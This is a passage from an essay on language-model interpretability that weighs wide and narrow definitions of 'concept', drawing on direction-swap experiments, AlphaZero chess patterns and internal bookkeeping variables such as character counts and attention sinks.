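The question about the first letter also tests recombination, because finding the first letter of a number is unrelated to wrapping text. The model can find the first letter of a character count, but only after putting the count into words. Inside the line-breaking mechanism, the count only helps determine whether the next word fits.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested recombination more broadly with prompts about the capital, language and continent of France. A concept that combines freely should work in all of these prompts. When they swapped the direction for France with the one for China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. The expected answer came first in 42 of 48 trials across all swaps between countries, but in none of the 48 trials with number words.

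The researchers offer two explanations for the failure with numbers. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or the code it uses for numbers may not line up with the directions for number words. The swap from 46 to 65 shows that such directions can matter. An untested possibility is that the number words failed because they were in the prompt, where attention heads could still read them in another form, whereas the model had to work out the character count itself.

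### The case for a wide definition

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) uses "concept" broadly enough to cover categories, evaluations and skills, whether or not people have names for them. By this standard, most of the variables in the table are concepts.

Their best example comes from chess. Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, found patterns in its play that top players didn't know, and taught them to four grandmasters. If the grandmasters had the concepts after the lessons, it seems arbitrary to say that AlphaZero had lacked them just because nobody had named them. A definition based on speech or consciousness would also exclude infants and animals without argument.

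Hewitt and colleagues think researchers should invent words for such machine concepts, because familiar words encourage false assumptions. In 2017, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron" whose activity correlated with a text's sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would call what it tracks $\text{sentiment}_M$, where $M$ stands for machine, as a reminder that it may differ from what people mean by sentiment. Haiku's count could likewise be called $\text{column}_M$, because it typically differs from the true column number by about 5 characters in the early layers and sometimes starts from "@@".

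Ordinary language can describe the variable as "characters since the last newline", and Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description may always be possible. They still argue for new words because short words are easier to combine, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse". A new word also shouldn't be so specific that it would almost never be useful, like a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table.

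Researchers coined "attention sink" and "ordering ID" to communicate with each other. Hewitt and colleagues want words that also work in communication with models. They add a new word to a model's vocabulary and train only its embedding. One such word controls the length of the model's responses. If it does so by changing the target that countdown heads read, it would be a word for a bookkeeping variable that works in communication between people and the model. Comparing the heads' keys with and without the new word could test this.

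### The case against it

If every reusable internal variable counts as a concept, the word "concept" excludes almost nothing. Most of the 10 million features in Haiku's dictionary might qualify. Attention sinks would too, since models reuse them in almost every text. Requiring the variable to track something would exclude sinks, but a car's fuel gauge would still qualify because it tracks the fuel level.

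A wide definition would also hide a difference found in experiments. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues measured how strongly each feature's readout concentrates on a few words. A feature for limits and ranges scored 20.9, and its top words were "limit" and its equivalents in several languages. A feature for the first digit of a page range scored 0.5, and one for the loop variable in a program that counts down scored 0.3. The top words for these two features were unrelated to what they tracked. At most about 15 per cent of features passed the researchers' threshold, after they excluded those that mainly trigger the next word. That share depends on the dictionary and on a method that can name only single tokens, but the contrast between the examples is large.

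The chess example doesn't require a wide definition either. The grandmasters could apply the patterns they learned to new positions, so those patterns would also count as concepts under a test that requires flexible use. In her case for infants, Carey likewise points to the several ways they use number. The two examples show that a concept doesn't need a name, but not that every reusable variable is a concept.

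The narrower definition of "concept" seems more useful here, because "representation" already covers states that track something and can be wrong. By this definition, the character count a model uses to break lines is a representation with nonconceptual content. An ordering ID is too, although it combines more freely. An attention sink is probably not a representation.

### Whether networks share human concepts

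The definition affects how much evidence a researcher needs before claiming that a network shares a human concept. Under the wide definition, the researcher has to show that the network tracks the same quantity as people do and uses it, so a probe alone isn't enough. Haiku and a person writing a card would then share a concept of how full the line is, although the person sees the space and the model adds up token lengths. Under the narrow definition, the researcher also has to change the variable and check that the answers to many unrelated questions change with it, as they did when China replaced France.

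The definition also affects predictions about future models. Hewitt and colleagues reject the view that larger models will come to share all our concepts as they improve, partly because a model that surpasses people will probably rely on ideas that people don't have. Bookkeeping variables suggest that the overlap between a model's concepts and ours depends on the model's design as well as its ability. Models count characters because people wrap text to fit a page, so better models will probably keep counting them. Attention sinks depend on how a model calculates attention, and gated attention removes most of them.
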